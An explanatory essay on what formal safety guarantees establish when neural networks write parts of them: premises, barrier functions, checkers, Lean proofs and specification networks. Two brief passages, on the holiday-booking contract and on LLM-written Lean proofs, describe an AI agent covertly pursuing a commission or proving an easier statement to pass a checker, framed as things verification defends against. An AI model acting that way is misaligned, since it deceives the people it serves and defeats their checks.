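# What a formal safety guarantee means when a neural network wrote the specification

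## What does a formal safety guarantee say, and which parts can a network write?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Researchers first applied it to programs in the 1960s, and chip designers now use it routinely. A well-known software example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages everything else on a computer). *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4's machine-checked proof as a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. When the specification describes a harm the system must not cause, the proof is a formal safety guarantee.

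Neural networks have begun to supply parts of such guarantees. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules that someone wrote down. One network may recognise the people a robot must avoid, another may predict where those people will walk, and a language model may translate a written safety rule into logic. A proof that relies on these parts can be mathematically correct and still leave a person at risk. The degree of risk depends on which part the network supplied.

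### The basic form of a guarantee

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure as a program with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to verify. The program outputs yes or no. A no typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. A yes sometimes comes with a certificate, a mathematical object such as a written-out proof, which a second program, the checker, can validate.

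Write S for the system, M for the model of the world around it and φ (the Greek letter phi) for the specification. The proven statement is then

S, placed in M, satisfies φ.

"Satisfies" means that φ holds in every run that M allows. This is the main advantage of a proof over testing, which covers only the runs that somebody tried. If M allows a person to step out of any aisle at any moment, the proof covers every such step, but it doesn't cover encounters with forklifts unless M includes them.

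The guarantee therefore depends heavily on M. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) says the reason to write M down is to make the assumptions about the environment explicit. This was manageable in the field's classic successes. A program runs on a processor whose behaviour its manufacturer has documented, and engineers who were unsure about the surroundings could let M include more behaviour than was possible, which errs on the safe side. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this carries over to a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and a model broad enough to include everything would produce more false alarms than engineers could handle.

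### Requirements, specifications and the world in between

In the 1990s the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out where the assumptions about the world belong. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments. The computer that controls the turnstile can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect an entry.

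Two facts about turnstiles link the computer's specification to the zoo's requirement: a visitor has to push the barrier before getting in, and nobody can push a locked barrier. So the computer can meet the requirement without observing entries, as long as it locks the barrier in time whenever the pushes have used up the coins. If a teenager vaults the barrier, the requirement fails even though the computer has met its specification.

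There are three kinds of statement here. The requirement (R) is a condition on the world that the customer wants. The machine specification (S, now a description of behaviour and no longer the system itself) mentions only events that the machine can sense or cause. The domain assumptions (W) describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, joins them in one line, which with W for the world reads

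W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by deduction. Jackson adds that the deduction must use no further knowledge of the environment, so if the argument relies on the barrier being too high to vault, W must include "nobody vaults the barrier".

In a formal proof, φ can be either the requirement itself, which can't be proved without W, or the machine specification, which is easier to prove but leaves the step from specification to requirement still to be made.

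A false domain assumption may have contributed to a serious incident when an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain. Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* reports that the braking logic may have assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. That assumption is false when the tyres skim over water, so a derivation that used it could have been correct at every step and still reached a false conclusion.

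### What a proof cannot reach

On 5 October 1960 the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. The station had detected its own radar signals reflected off the rising moon.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith thought that a proof of correctness, which the station's software lacked, would not have prevented the false alarm. Engineers write both a program and its specification in terms of a model of the world, which leaves most of the world out, as any usable model must. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree. If the model omits the moon, they can agree and the alarm will still sound at moonrise.

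Smith distinguished the relationship between a program and a model from the relationship between that model and the world. Logic has a precise theory of the first, but he wrote that no theory exists for the second. He wanted his colleagues to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". He extended the point to simulation, since a simulated warehouse is also built from a model and cannot reveal what the model omits.

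Smith's argument from scale is out of date. He observed that the proofs of his day reached programs of several hundred lines at most, and proofs now cover a complete operating-system kernel, which is far longer. His argument about models still holds, because a more powerful prover strengthens only the first relationship. Its force varies by subject, as Smith allowed. He thought modelling had its best chance in orderly domains, such as warehouse inventories, and a much weaker one where people act on their own intentions, so a warehouse with people walking about in it fits both descriptions.

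Proofs are still useful, but "guarantee" can mean two different things. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) defines an abstract guarantee as a property of the model, data and other materials used at design time, and an operational guarantee as a property of the real system in its real surroundings. The operational guarantee follows from the abstract one if the assumptions linking them are true of the particular deployment.

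A proof can deliver a conditional guarantee, which is a statement of the form "if these premises hold, the system never violates the specification". A premise is anything the proof assumes without proving. End-to-end assurance is justified confidence that the deployed system will not cause the harm in question, and it needs evidence for the premises as well as the proof. If a premise is false, the proof is no longer a reason to expect safety, though the system may still run for years without hurting anyone.

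Engineers do not always state their premises carefully. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers, published between 2014 and 2024, on systems that combine software with physical machinery, and extracted 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees. They sorted the assumptions by hand, which involved judgement. The papers often left assumptions about sensing and perception vague, and rarely stated those about neural components explicitly. These are the assumptions that matter most once a network is part of the guarantee.

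### A warehouse robot

Suppose, for example, that a warehouse robot carries goods and must stay at least 1 m from people. Ceiling cameras feed a neural network, the camera network, which estimates the distance from the robot to the nearest person. The controller is ordinary code with one rule: the robot may drive only while the latest estimate is at least 3 m, and otherwise it brakes.

The requirement that the robot stay at least 1 m from people can't be proved as stated, because no controller can keep a parked robot 1 m away from a person who walks up to it. Jackson and Zave describe a similar problem in their zoo example, where the customer wanted everyone who had paid to be able to get in. A police cordon could prevent that, so they required only that the machine itself not prevent it. For the robot, a provable version is that whenever the robot is moving, the nearest person is at least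 1 m away.

Why 3 m? Suppose that the robot's top speed is 1 m/s, that its brakes take off 2 m/s every second, and that people walk at up to 1.5 m/s. A new picture arrives every 0.1 s, and the brakes engage at most 0.2 s after the picture that calls for them. In the worst case the robot therefore drives on for 0.3 s after the last reassuring picture and then needs another 0.5 s to stop. It covers 0.3 m at full speed and 0.25 m while braking. A person walking towards it covers 1.2 m in the same 0.8 s. If the camera network may overstate the distance by up to 0.25 m, the threshold has to be

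1 + 0.3 + 0.25 + 1.2 + 0.25 = 3 m.

Each figure in that sum rests on something that has to be true in the warehouse. These are all the premises, by name:

| Premise | What has to be true | One way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The camera network never overstates the distance to the nearest person by more than 0.25 m | A rack hides someone from the cameras |
| Walking | Nobody moves faster than 1.5 m/s | Someone runs for a closing door |
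| Timing | Pictures arrive every 0.1 s, and the brakes engage within 0.2 s of a picture that calls for them | The wireless link stalls |
| Motion | The robot never exceeds 1 m/s, and braking takes off at least 2 m/s every second | There is oil on the floor |
| Start | The robot is at rest when the controller takes over | An operator switches modes during a drive |
| Code | The robot runs the same rule that appears in the proof | A software update changes the threshold |
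| Meaning | The formal conclusion describes the harm that the warehouse wants to prevent | The formula measures from the robot's centre, and its load sticks out |
| Checker | The checker accepts only valid proofs | The checker has a bug |

The guarantee is that if all eight premises hold, the nearest person is at least 1 m away whenever the robot is moving. The deduction uses only the first five premises. A reader needs the other three to get from a theorem about symbols to a belief about this robot.

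Some premises are much easier to support than others. A technician can measure the braking on a clean floor in an afternoon. Reading is harder to support because it covers every picture the cameras will ever take, including pictures of people crouching, carrying boxes or wearing costumes. A missed person counts as an error of several metres. Seshia and colleagues asked how one could specify a module that tells humans from other objects, and recommended specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead. A requirement to keep a minimum distance is easy to write down, as they point out. But the difficulty returns when someone has to defend Reading, because Reading is itself a specification of the camera network.

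### Four places where a network can enter

A network can write the text of the specification. A language model might read the site's safety manual and produce the formula for "at least 1 m away whenever moving", and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) also allows for specifications that come out of a learning process. The premise this affects is Meaning. People also write specifications that fail to capture what they intended. In Smith's example, a program should split a number C into two factors, and the specification is A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The proof is valid, but the author forgot to rule out the trivial answer. Once the author has ruled out 1, the program can still return −1 and −14.

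The second part a network can supply is a predicate, a test inside the specification that comes out true or false, such as "a person is within 1 m". Jackson held that each basic term in a formal description needs a designation, an informal rule for recognising what the term refers to in the world. For example, Mother(x, y) is true when x is the genetic mother of y. Such rules are never perfect, so he concluded that no claim about the finished system can be more accurate than the designations under it. For the robot, the designation might be the distance a tape measure would show between the robot's edge and the nearest human body, but the system uses the camera network's output in place of that measurement.

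That kind of substitution has gone wrong with much simpler equipment. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open, because the indicator was wired to the current in the electromagnet that operated the valve. Jackson lists the missing designation for "valve shut" as one of the things that made the mistake easy.

The proof can avoid the Reading premise if φ is about the readings themselves, for example that the robot brakes within 0.2 s whenever a reading falls below 3 m. The proof is then short and does not depend on the cameras being right, but its conclusion is only about readings. Drawing a conclusion about people requires the Reading premise again.

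Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi make this trade openly in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026). In their scheme, an AI agent must attach to every action a proof that the action respects an agreed contract. One sample contract, for a family holiday, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The rating comes from a fixed AI model with a fixed prompt, and both parties accept it as the truth. The proofs establish that every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7. Any guarantee beyond the records needs two further assumptions. Fidelity means that the records remain a valid description of the world. Adequacy means that if the records comply with the contract, any world that fits them is safe.

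The world model is the third part a network can write. Walking is a crude premise because it assumes that anyone might head straight for the robot at any moment, and it accounts for 1.2 m of the 3 m threshold. A network trained on recordings of the warehouse could predict where each person will be a second from now and let the robot pass much closer. Seshia and colleagues had already built models of human drivers from experiments in driving simulators. They warned that the accuracy of learned models of people depends on the quantity and quality of the data, and wanted verification to account for the uncertainty in such models. A learned predictor would replace Walking with the premise that real people stay within its predictions.

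The last part is the certificate, which turns the sum above into a proof that covers every possible run. A network could write the proof line by line, or it could propose a barrier function, a formula that marks out a region the robot never leaves. In the holiday contract, the agent writes its own proofs, and a small checker examines each one before the agent can act. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine an agent whose company earns a commission from one hotel, which the agent tries to book without a rating. The statement it would have to prove is false, so the checker rejects any proof it submits. Their theorem holds even for a malicious agent, because it doesn't depend on where the proofs come from.

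The certificate seems to differ from the specification, predicates and world model, and Smith's two relationships suggest why. A certificate's validity depends only on S, M and φ, which are all formal objects, so a program can check it. The other three have to match something outside the formalism. A formula has to capture the safety manual, a reading has to match a tape measure, and a prediction has to match tomorrow's footsteps. The thesis to test is that a checker can verify a learned certificate, while a learned specification, predicate or world model usually enters the guarantee as a premise.

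An exception can arise when the warehouse already has a formula that its engineers trust. A checker may be able to prove that the language model's version is equivalent to it. It then no longer matters that a language model wrote the new formula, though the guarantee still assumes that the engineers are right to trust the old one.

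## When is it harmless that a network wrote part of the proof?

It is easy to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 but harder to find those factors. The check gives the same result whether the factors came from a textbook, a lucky guess or a neural network. Safety certificates can work this way. A well-developed example in control engineering is the control barrier function, a formula that defines a region of safe states and restricts the controller's commands so that the system stays inside it.

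### A barrier for the warehouse robot

A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state of the system. For the robot, the state might consist of its speed and its distance from the nearest person. Two conditions make h a valid barrier. Every state where h is zero or more must be safe, and in each of those states the controller must have at least one command, within the limits of the motors and brakes, that achieves

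ḣ ≥ −αh.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The inequality lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. If h starts at or above zero and the inequality holds at every moment, then after t seconds h is at least its starting value times e^(−αt), which is never negative. A system that starts in the region where h ≥ 0 therefore stays there. Control engineers call this property forward invariance. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) defined safety in these terms in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, with cars as the main intended application.

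Take a simplified robot that drives straight at a person who is standing still, and suppose that it can change speed instantly. If d is the distance in metres and v the speed, then ḋ = −v. Let h = d − 1, so that h ≥ 0 exactly when the robot is at least 1 m away, and let α be 1 per second. Since ḣ = −v, the condition becomes

v ≤ d − 1.

At 3 m the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s, at 2 m up to 1 m/s, and at 1.1 m only up to 0.1 m/s. Even if it always drives as fast as the rule permits, its distance to the 1 m line shrinks by about 63% each second but never reaches zero, so the robot never crosses the line.

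A safety filter enforces this rule on a planner that doesn't account for it. At each step, the filter replaces the planner's command with the closest command that satisfies the inequality. In this example, that is the planner's speed or d − 1, whichever is lower. The robot in the previous section can't exceed 1 m/s, so the filter wouldn't change its speed until the robot came within 2 m.

For larger systems, engineers usually write the motion as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, u is the command, and f and g describe the physics. The inequality is then linear in the command, so finding the closest safe command is a quadratic program, a small and well-understood optimisation problem.

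However, a quadratic program sometimes has no solution. Suppose the person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s. Now ḋ = −v − 1.5, and the condition is v ≤ d − 2.5. At a distance of 1 m the robot would have to reverse at 1.5 m/s, which is faster than it can go, so h = d − 1 is not a valid barrier for this version of the problem. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this conflict between safety and actuator limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, and give tests for whether the filter always has a solution within a given region. The warehouse avoided the problem by requiring the 1 m distance only while the robot is moving.

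### Why engineers train networks to represent h

Unlike the simplified robot, a real one can't stop instantly. Its controller may only be able to set the acceleration, with brakes that slow it by at most 2 m/s every second. In that case h = d − 1 fails even when the person stands still, because a robot 1.01 m away and moving toward the person at 1 m/s will come within 1 m even if it brakes as hard as it can.

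A better barrier also subtracts the stopping distance:

h = d − 1 − v²/4.

Under full braking, the distance d and the stopping distance v²/4 shrink at the same rate. So h stays constant, and the controller always has a command that satisfies the inequality.

This barrier was easy to find because the system has two variables and constant braking. For more complicated systems, engineers often use sum-of-squares programming, which searches for a polynomial barrier. According to *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025), this method generally needs the dynamics to be polynomial too, and the engineer has to choose suitable polynomial terms in advance. One standard benchmark with only two variables reportedly needs a polynomial of degree six or more.

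A neural network can represent a much wider range of shapes, so it can often certify a larger region. A barrier that certifies only a small region makes the robot stop when it doesn't need to. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) covers barriers and two other common types of certificate that networks can represent: Lyapunov functions, which show that a system settles down, and contraction metrics.

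Vertovec and colleagues train their networks in two phases. The network first learns to give positive values to safe states and negative values to unsafe ones. The second phase adds a penalty for sampled states that violate the barrier inequality. The result is only a candidate barrier, because low penalties on the samples don't show that the inequality holds between them. *SEEV* (2024) warns that a trained barrier may not ensure safety.

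### How a checker covers every state

After training, the weights are fixed and h is an ordinary formula, though a long one. The claim about it is ordinary mathematics too: every state with h ≥ 0 is safe and has a permitted command that satisfies the inequality. There are infinitely many such states, so the checker can't try them one by one. It has to find a counterexample or prove that none exists.

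*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as a loop. A learner trains the barrier, often together with the controller, and a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is a state that breaks the conditions. Any counterexample it finds goes into the training data for the next round. The loop ends when the verifier proves there are no counterexamples, or when time runs out. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2023) puts the verifier inside the training process in this way. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) adds 20 slightly altered copies of each counterexample to the training data to speed up the loop.

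If the loop ends in a proof, how the network learned doesn't matter, just as it didn't matter who wrote the proofs in the holiday contract. The theorem guarantees that the system is safe for any function with the required properties.

The most exact checks rely on the network being built from ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the state space into flat-sided regions. Within each region, the same neurons are active, so h is linear. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) use this structure to check systems whose controller is already fixed. They prove that such a system stays in the region h ≥ 0 if and only if its motion never points outwards at the surface where h = 0. Their program finds one point on that surface and then follows the surface from one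 linear region to the next, ignoring the rest of the state space.

The condition is "if and only if", so a violation proves that the barrier is invalid. Ren and colleagues checked 24 neural networks trained as candidate barriers for four systems with two to six state variables, and found 17 valid and seven invalid. The check slows down quickly as the networks grow. On the six-variable system, it took about 90 times as long with two layers of 12 neurons as with two layers of 8.

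Vertovec and colleagues gave up exactness to handle larger networks and neurons with smooth responses. Their method, linear bound propagation, divides a two-dimensional state space into triangles, and a higher-dimensional one into the equivalent shapes. For each triangle, it computes two linear functions that bound the network's output from above and below, and it bounds the network's slope and the system's dynamics similarly. If the worst case under these bounds satisfies the inequality, every point in the triangle does. If even the best case violates it, the barrier is invalid. Otherwise the bounds are too loose to decide, so the program cuts the triangle in two and tries again.

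On one network with two layers of 64 neurons, this took 1.7 seconds, while dReal, a general-purpose solver for formulas about real numbers, took more than ten minutes. The method also certified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in under two and a half minutes, while dReal ran out of time. The physical systems were small, though. Several had two state variables, and a cart balancing a pole had four. The slowest check took 36 minutes and examined more than three million regions, even though the network had only two layers of 64 neurons, so the difficulty depends on the system as well as the size of the network.

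### When the check fails or the warehouse changes

Henzinger and colleagues used the SEEV tool, which performs exact checks on ReLU barriers, to verify barriers for a satellite that approaches another satellite. The state has six variables, three for relative position and three for relative velocity. They tried four networks:

| Network | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Valid | 50 seconds |
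| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Valid | 253 seconds |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No answer | Over 2 hours |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Invalid | 6 seconds |

The largest network got the fastest answer, probably because one bad state is enough to refute a barrier.

For cases like the third network, Henzinger and colleagues propose checking the barrier while the system runs. Every 0.1 seconds, a monitor computes which states the satellite could reach over the next few seconds, given the limits on its thrusters, and verifies only the part of the barrier relevant to those states. If the check fails, a backup controller can take over. The checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even when they covered the next 20 seconds.

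The monitor also showed that the third network, whose validity the two-hour check had left open, was invalid, although it was good enough over parts of the state space. The monitor found violations of the barrier conditions in 5 of 323 test runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. Monitoring gives a more limited guarantee than a full proof because it covers only the near future. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that the backup controller may not have time to react near the edge of the certified region.

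A valid barrier can also go out of date. Suppose the warehouse installs a new rack in the middle of an aisle. The old proof is still correct, but it concerns a warehouse without the rack. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the old barrier everywhere except in a box around the new obstacle. Inside the box, their program first reuses the old barrier network and recomputes only the weights in its last layer, which is fast. If that fails, it adjusts the controller as well, and as a last resort it retrains both the barrier and the controller for the box alone. It then verifies that the system stays safe as it moves into or out of the box.

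Lv and colleagues added five obstacles to each of four simulated systems, and the repair always succeeded. On a pendulum, the first repair took more than 15 minutes and the next two took under 90 seconds each. Training a new barrier from scratch did not finish within two hours. The repaired systems performed their tasks somewhat worse, losing 16% of their reward on average. Until a repair is complete, no proof covers the area around the new rack, so a cautious operator would keep the robot away from it.

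### Proofs that a language model writes

The same division of labour works for written proofs. Lean is a proof assistant, a system in which people or programs write proofs in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so the user doesn't need to understand the argument.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines Lean with barriers. A language model proposes a barrier formula and, where needed, a controller. The software then turns the safety claim into a list of statements to prove. Automatic solvers try most of these first, and a language model writes Lean proofs for those the solvers can't settle or the software sends straight to Lean.

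In one of their examples, a system with two variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc centred on the point (2, 2). The model proposed

h = 1 − x₁² − x₂²,

which is positive inside a circle of radius 1. There were four statements to prove: that the controller's commands stay within their limits, that h is non-negative at every starting point, that it is negative throughout the forbidden disc, and that it is increasing wherever it equals zero. Solvers proved the first three. The last contained a cosine, and the only suitable solver gave up after 30 seconds. The language model's first two Lean proofs failed, one because it cited a lemma that didn't exist under that name. Lean accepted the third.

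The model could change the proof but not the statement, and the software rejected any proof that contained placeholders or extra axioms. Without these restrictions, a language model could pass the kernel's check by proving something easier than the safety claim. The kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the statement it is given, so somebody has to make sure that the statement is the right one.

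Cao and colleagues verified certificates for 81 of 105 benchmark problems. Those 81 problems involved 296 statements, of which solvers proved 253 and Lean proved the other 43. For most of the statements, the user therefore has to trust a solver's result that no counterexample exists, and solvers are much larger programs than Lean's kernel. Any of these programs could have bugs, so a machine-written certificate still depends on the Checker premise from the robot's list.

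### "Verified" can mean less than a proof

Papers on learned barriers use "verified" and "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. Cao and colleagues ran five earlier methods on 51 systems. Together, the methods verified 19 systems by their own criteria, which in some cases ignored a small area around the origin or accepted a numerical tolerance. Only 11 of those results held when Cao and colleagues applied the exact conditions. For four of the other eight, the solver had returned "δ-sat", which means that the claim either fails or comes within a small tolerance of failing, so those certificates may be valid but are unproven.

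Other papers use statistics. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) presents a verification strategy for neural barriers based on conformal prediction. In this technique, engineers measure a model's errors on examples kept out of training and use them to choose a safety margin. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) shows that, after engineers shift the barrier inwards by this margin, a state that the barrier classes as safe is actually safe with a probability of at least, say, 99%.

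A probabilistic guarantee can be useful when a full proof is out of reach. But it describes states drawn at random, so a barrier could satisfy it and still be wrong in one narrow doorway that the robot uses every day. The probability also depends on where the new states come from. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) states that new data must be exchangeable with the calibration data, which means that shuffling the two together would not change the probabilities.

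Samples can form part of a proof if we know how much the quantity being checked can change between them. Lv and colleagues check their repaired barriers on a grid and require each inequality to hold with a margin. Suppose every state is within 1 cm of a grid point, and the quantity in the inequality can't change by more than 2 units per metre. A margin of 0.02 at each grid point is then enough to cover every state in between. Passing a large number of tests doesn't establish a limit on how fast the quantity can change, so it doesn't prove that the inequality holds between the tested states.

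### What a verified barrier takes as given

An engineer could work out h = d − 1 − v²/4 for the warehouse robot by hand, or h could be a neural network that a checker has verified against the same equations. Both guarantees depend on the same facts about the warehouse. The guarantee for the network relies more on the checker, because the proof is too long for a person to follow, but it requires no assumption about how well the network was trained.

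A checker can confirm that h satisfies the inequality whenever ḋ = −v, because that is a claim about formulas. Someone has to measure whether the distance between this robot and the nearest person really changes at the rate −v, which is a premise of the proof. A verified barrier depends on at least four such premises about the world, however good the checker is.

The proof assumes that the equations of motion are right. Vertovec and colleagues' method also works when the dynamics are themselves a neural network, but the proof is then about the network's version of the system. Zhou and colleagues use learned dynamics and allow for their error when they verify the barrier. They estimate that error as the largest one found on a grid of sampled states, with no extra allowance for the gaps between grid points. The proof depends on this estimate, which the verifier doesn't check.

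The proof also assumes that the actuators perform as modelled. The barrier d − 1 − v²/4 assumes that the brakes slow the robot by 2 m/s every second. If oil on the floor halves that rate, a robot that starts braking from 1 m/s at a distance of 1.25 m needs half a metre to stop and ends up 0.75 m from the person instead of 1 m, even though every step of the proof is still valid. Delays have a similar effect, since the inequality has to hold continuously and the robot gets a new picture only ten times a second.

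The filter also relies on the Reading premise, because it computes h from the camera network's distance estimate. If that estimate is larger than the real distance, the filter may permit an unsafe speed.

Finally, someone has to say which states are unsafe. The repair method of Lv and colleagues takes the location of a new obstacle as an input from the system's perception software. If the cameras miss the new rack, the repair never starts, and the robot keeps operating with a certificate that is valid for the warehouse as it was before the rack was added.

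## What is proved when the predicates are neural networks?

The warehouse engineers could write "unsafe" as a formula, d < 1, because the cameras supplied the number d. Other requirements are harder to write as formulas. A self-driving car has to slow down when a stop sign comes into view, and nobody knows a formula over pixels that picks out exactly the images that contain a stop sign. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who had such a formula could use it as the detector and wouldn't need machine learning.

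One proposal is to specify the property with a second neural network, called a specification network, in place of a formula. The resulting proofs are exact, but they show only that the network being verified agrees with the specification network.

### A network inside the formula

Let f be the network that drives the car. It receives a picture from the front camera and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". An engineer trains a second network, g, only to recognise stop signs. It outputs "yes" or "no". The requirement is now that, for every picture x, if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

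Xie and colleagues designed a small language for such statements, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language, or NESAL. In NESAL the stop-sign property reads

{x₁ = x₂}

y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)

{y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

The first line is a condition on the inputs, here that both networks receive the same picture. The second line runs the networks and stores their outputs, and the third is the condition the outputs must meet.

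To prove the property, a program translates both networks into equations, with one variable for the output of each neuron. It then adds the conditions that g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate", so any solution is a picture that violates the property. If a solver shows that no solution exists, the property holds for every possible picture. If it finds one, the values of the input variables are the pixels of a counterexample.

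Nothing in these equations distinguishes g's neurons from f's, so Xie and colleagues could use an existing verifier, Marabou, after extending it to accept several networks at once. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) still lists properties of several networks among those that a mainstream specification language could not express. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) observe in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that engineers got round this by merging the networks into one file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. Their new version of the standard query language accepts several networks in one query and has a label for queries that treat a network as calculating with exact real numbers. Deployed networks round their numbers, so a proof about the exact version may not hold for them.

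*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) combines networks and logical rules into a single structure that standard network verifiers can check. In its driving example, one network detects objects and another selects the car's action.

### Fifty proofs in 2,200 tasks

Xie and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits and on ten classes of German traffic signs. They tried to prove three properties:

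- If g recognises a picture as belonging to a certain class, f assigns it to that class.
- If a picture resembles the training data, f classifies it with high confidence.
- Two networks with different architectures give nearly the same outputs.

Training five sets of networks and varying the thresholds produced 2,200 tasks, 2,000 of which were versions of the second property. The networks were tiny, with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons, and the traffic-sign pictures measured only 16 by 16 pixels.

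The solver proved the first property for all the traffic-sign networks, 50 tasks in total. It ran out of time on one digit task and found counterexamples in all the others. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties, so it is unsurprising that so many tasks failed.

The 50 successes are odder because the property covers every possible input, including pure noise, so f would have to agree with g even on noise that g misclassified as a sign. Xie and colleagues attribute the result to the low resolution of the pictures. But g may never have recognised anything, in which case "if g recognises this sign, so does f" is true whatever f does. A detector for one class in ten can be right about 90% of the time by always outputting "no", and for this task g had only three layers of five neurons. Xie and colleagues report neither g's accuracy nor whether it ever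 recognised a sign. Running g on a few hundred real signs would settle the question.

### What agreement between f and g is worth

Suppose a picture consisted of a single number, its redness r, between 0 and 1. The specification network g outputs "yes" when r is above 0.7, and f brakes when r is above 0.6. Then f brakes whenever g detects a sign, and a solver can prove it.

Suppose the car approaches a faded stop sign with r = 0.5. Since g outputs "no", the property requires nothing, and f drives on. When the car approaches a red lorry with r = 0.9, the property requires it to brake, and it does so unnecessarily. Both errors are compatible with the proof. The solver can also return a counterexample when f is right and g is wrong, as it would for the lorry if f had learned to ignore lorries.

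The theorem is still useful. If f brakes wherever g detects a stop sign, f can fail to brake only at stop signs that g misses. So if g misses one stop sign in 100 on the roads where the car will drive, f fails to brake at no more than one in 100. The proof lets us apply evidence about g to f, but it doesn't provide that evidence, so g's miss rate must be estimated statistically.

More recent work often replaces the specially trained g with a general vision-language model such as CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a caption. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) starts from a written requirement that an experimental NASA rover, once on its path, must eventually reach a traffic cone. The paper translates this into temporal logic, which describes the order of events, and builds a program that checks the formula against a sequence of pictures. The predicates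 "on path" and "cone encounter" are true when CLIP's similarity score is above 0.4. The logic is exact, but a result of "true" establishes only that the scores crossed this threshold in the right order, not that the rover reached a cone.

In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), a vision-language model can answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and "unknown" counts as "false". Whether that is cautious depends on how the predicate is worded. If a warehouse robot's predicate is "the aisle is clear", an answer of "unknown" stops the robot, but if it is "there is a person in the aisle", the same answer lets the robot drive. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still recommend networks inside specifications as one way to state properties. But they want perception components to report "unknown" explicitly, so that the rest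 of the system doesn't treat an uncertain prediction as a fact.

### Separate training and official reference networks

The solver can't find an error that f and g share, so Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture and different training settings. They did not test this advice.

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) provide a little evidence for it in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. They wanted to prove that an image classifier relies on sensible concepts, for example that whenever it predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" is more strongly present than "ears". CLIP supplied the concepts. Verifying CLIP's image network together with the classifier would have been too much for a solver, so they trained a simple map from the classifier's internal representation to CLIP's. They then had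 to verify only the classifier's last layer, which took seconds. However, the predicates now depended on the classifier's earlier layers.

Mangal and colleagues show a picture of a plane that the classifier took for a ship. CLIP, which was trained separately, recognised the plane correctly on its own but repeated the error when it worked from the classifier's representation. The same thing happened with a ship that the classifier took for a frog. Two pictures chosen as illustrations can't show how often this happens. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are sound only relative to the meaning that the learned map gives to each concept.

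In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026), a vision-language model writes a medical report from an image, with separate sections for findings and conclusions. A solver then checks the diagnoses against the findings and a set of clinical rules. The paper describes the result as a guarantee of internal consistency. No second network processes the image, so if the model misses a sign of fluid around the lung, the findings omit it, and a report that also omits the diagnosis can pass.

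Training f and g on separate data can help if they miss different signs. Suppose that f misses 2 stop signs in 100, g misses 1 in 100, and the misses are unrelated. If engineers retrain f until it brakes at every sign that g detects, and nothing else about f changes, f will miss only the signs that both networks originally missed, or 2 in 10,000. But the proof establishes only that f misses at most 1 in 100. The lower figure depends on the misses being unrelated, and separate data can't ensure that, because a sign half hidden by a branch is hard for any network.

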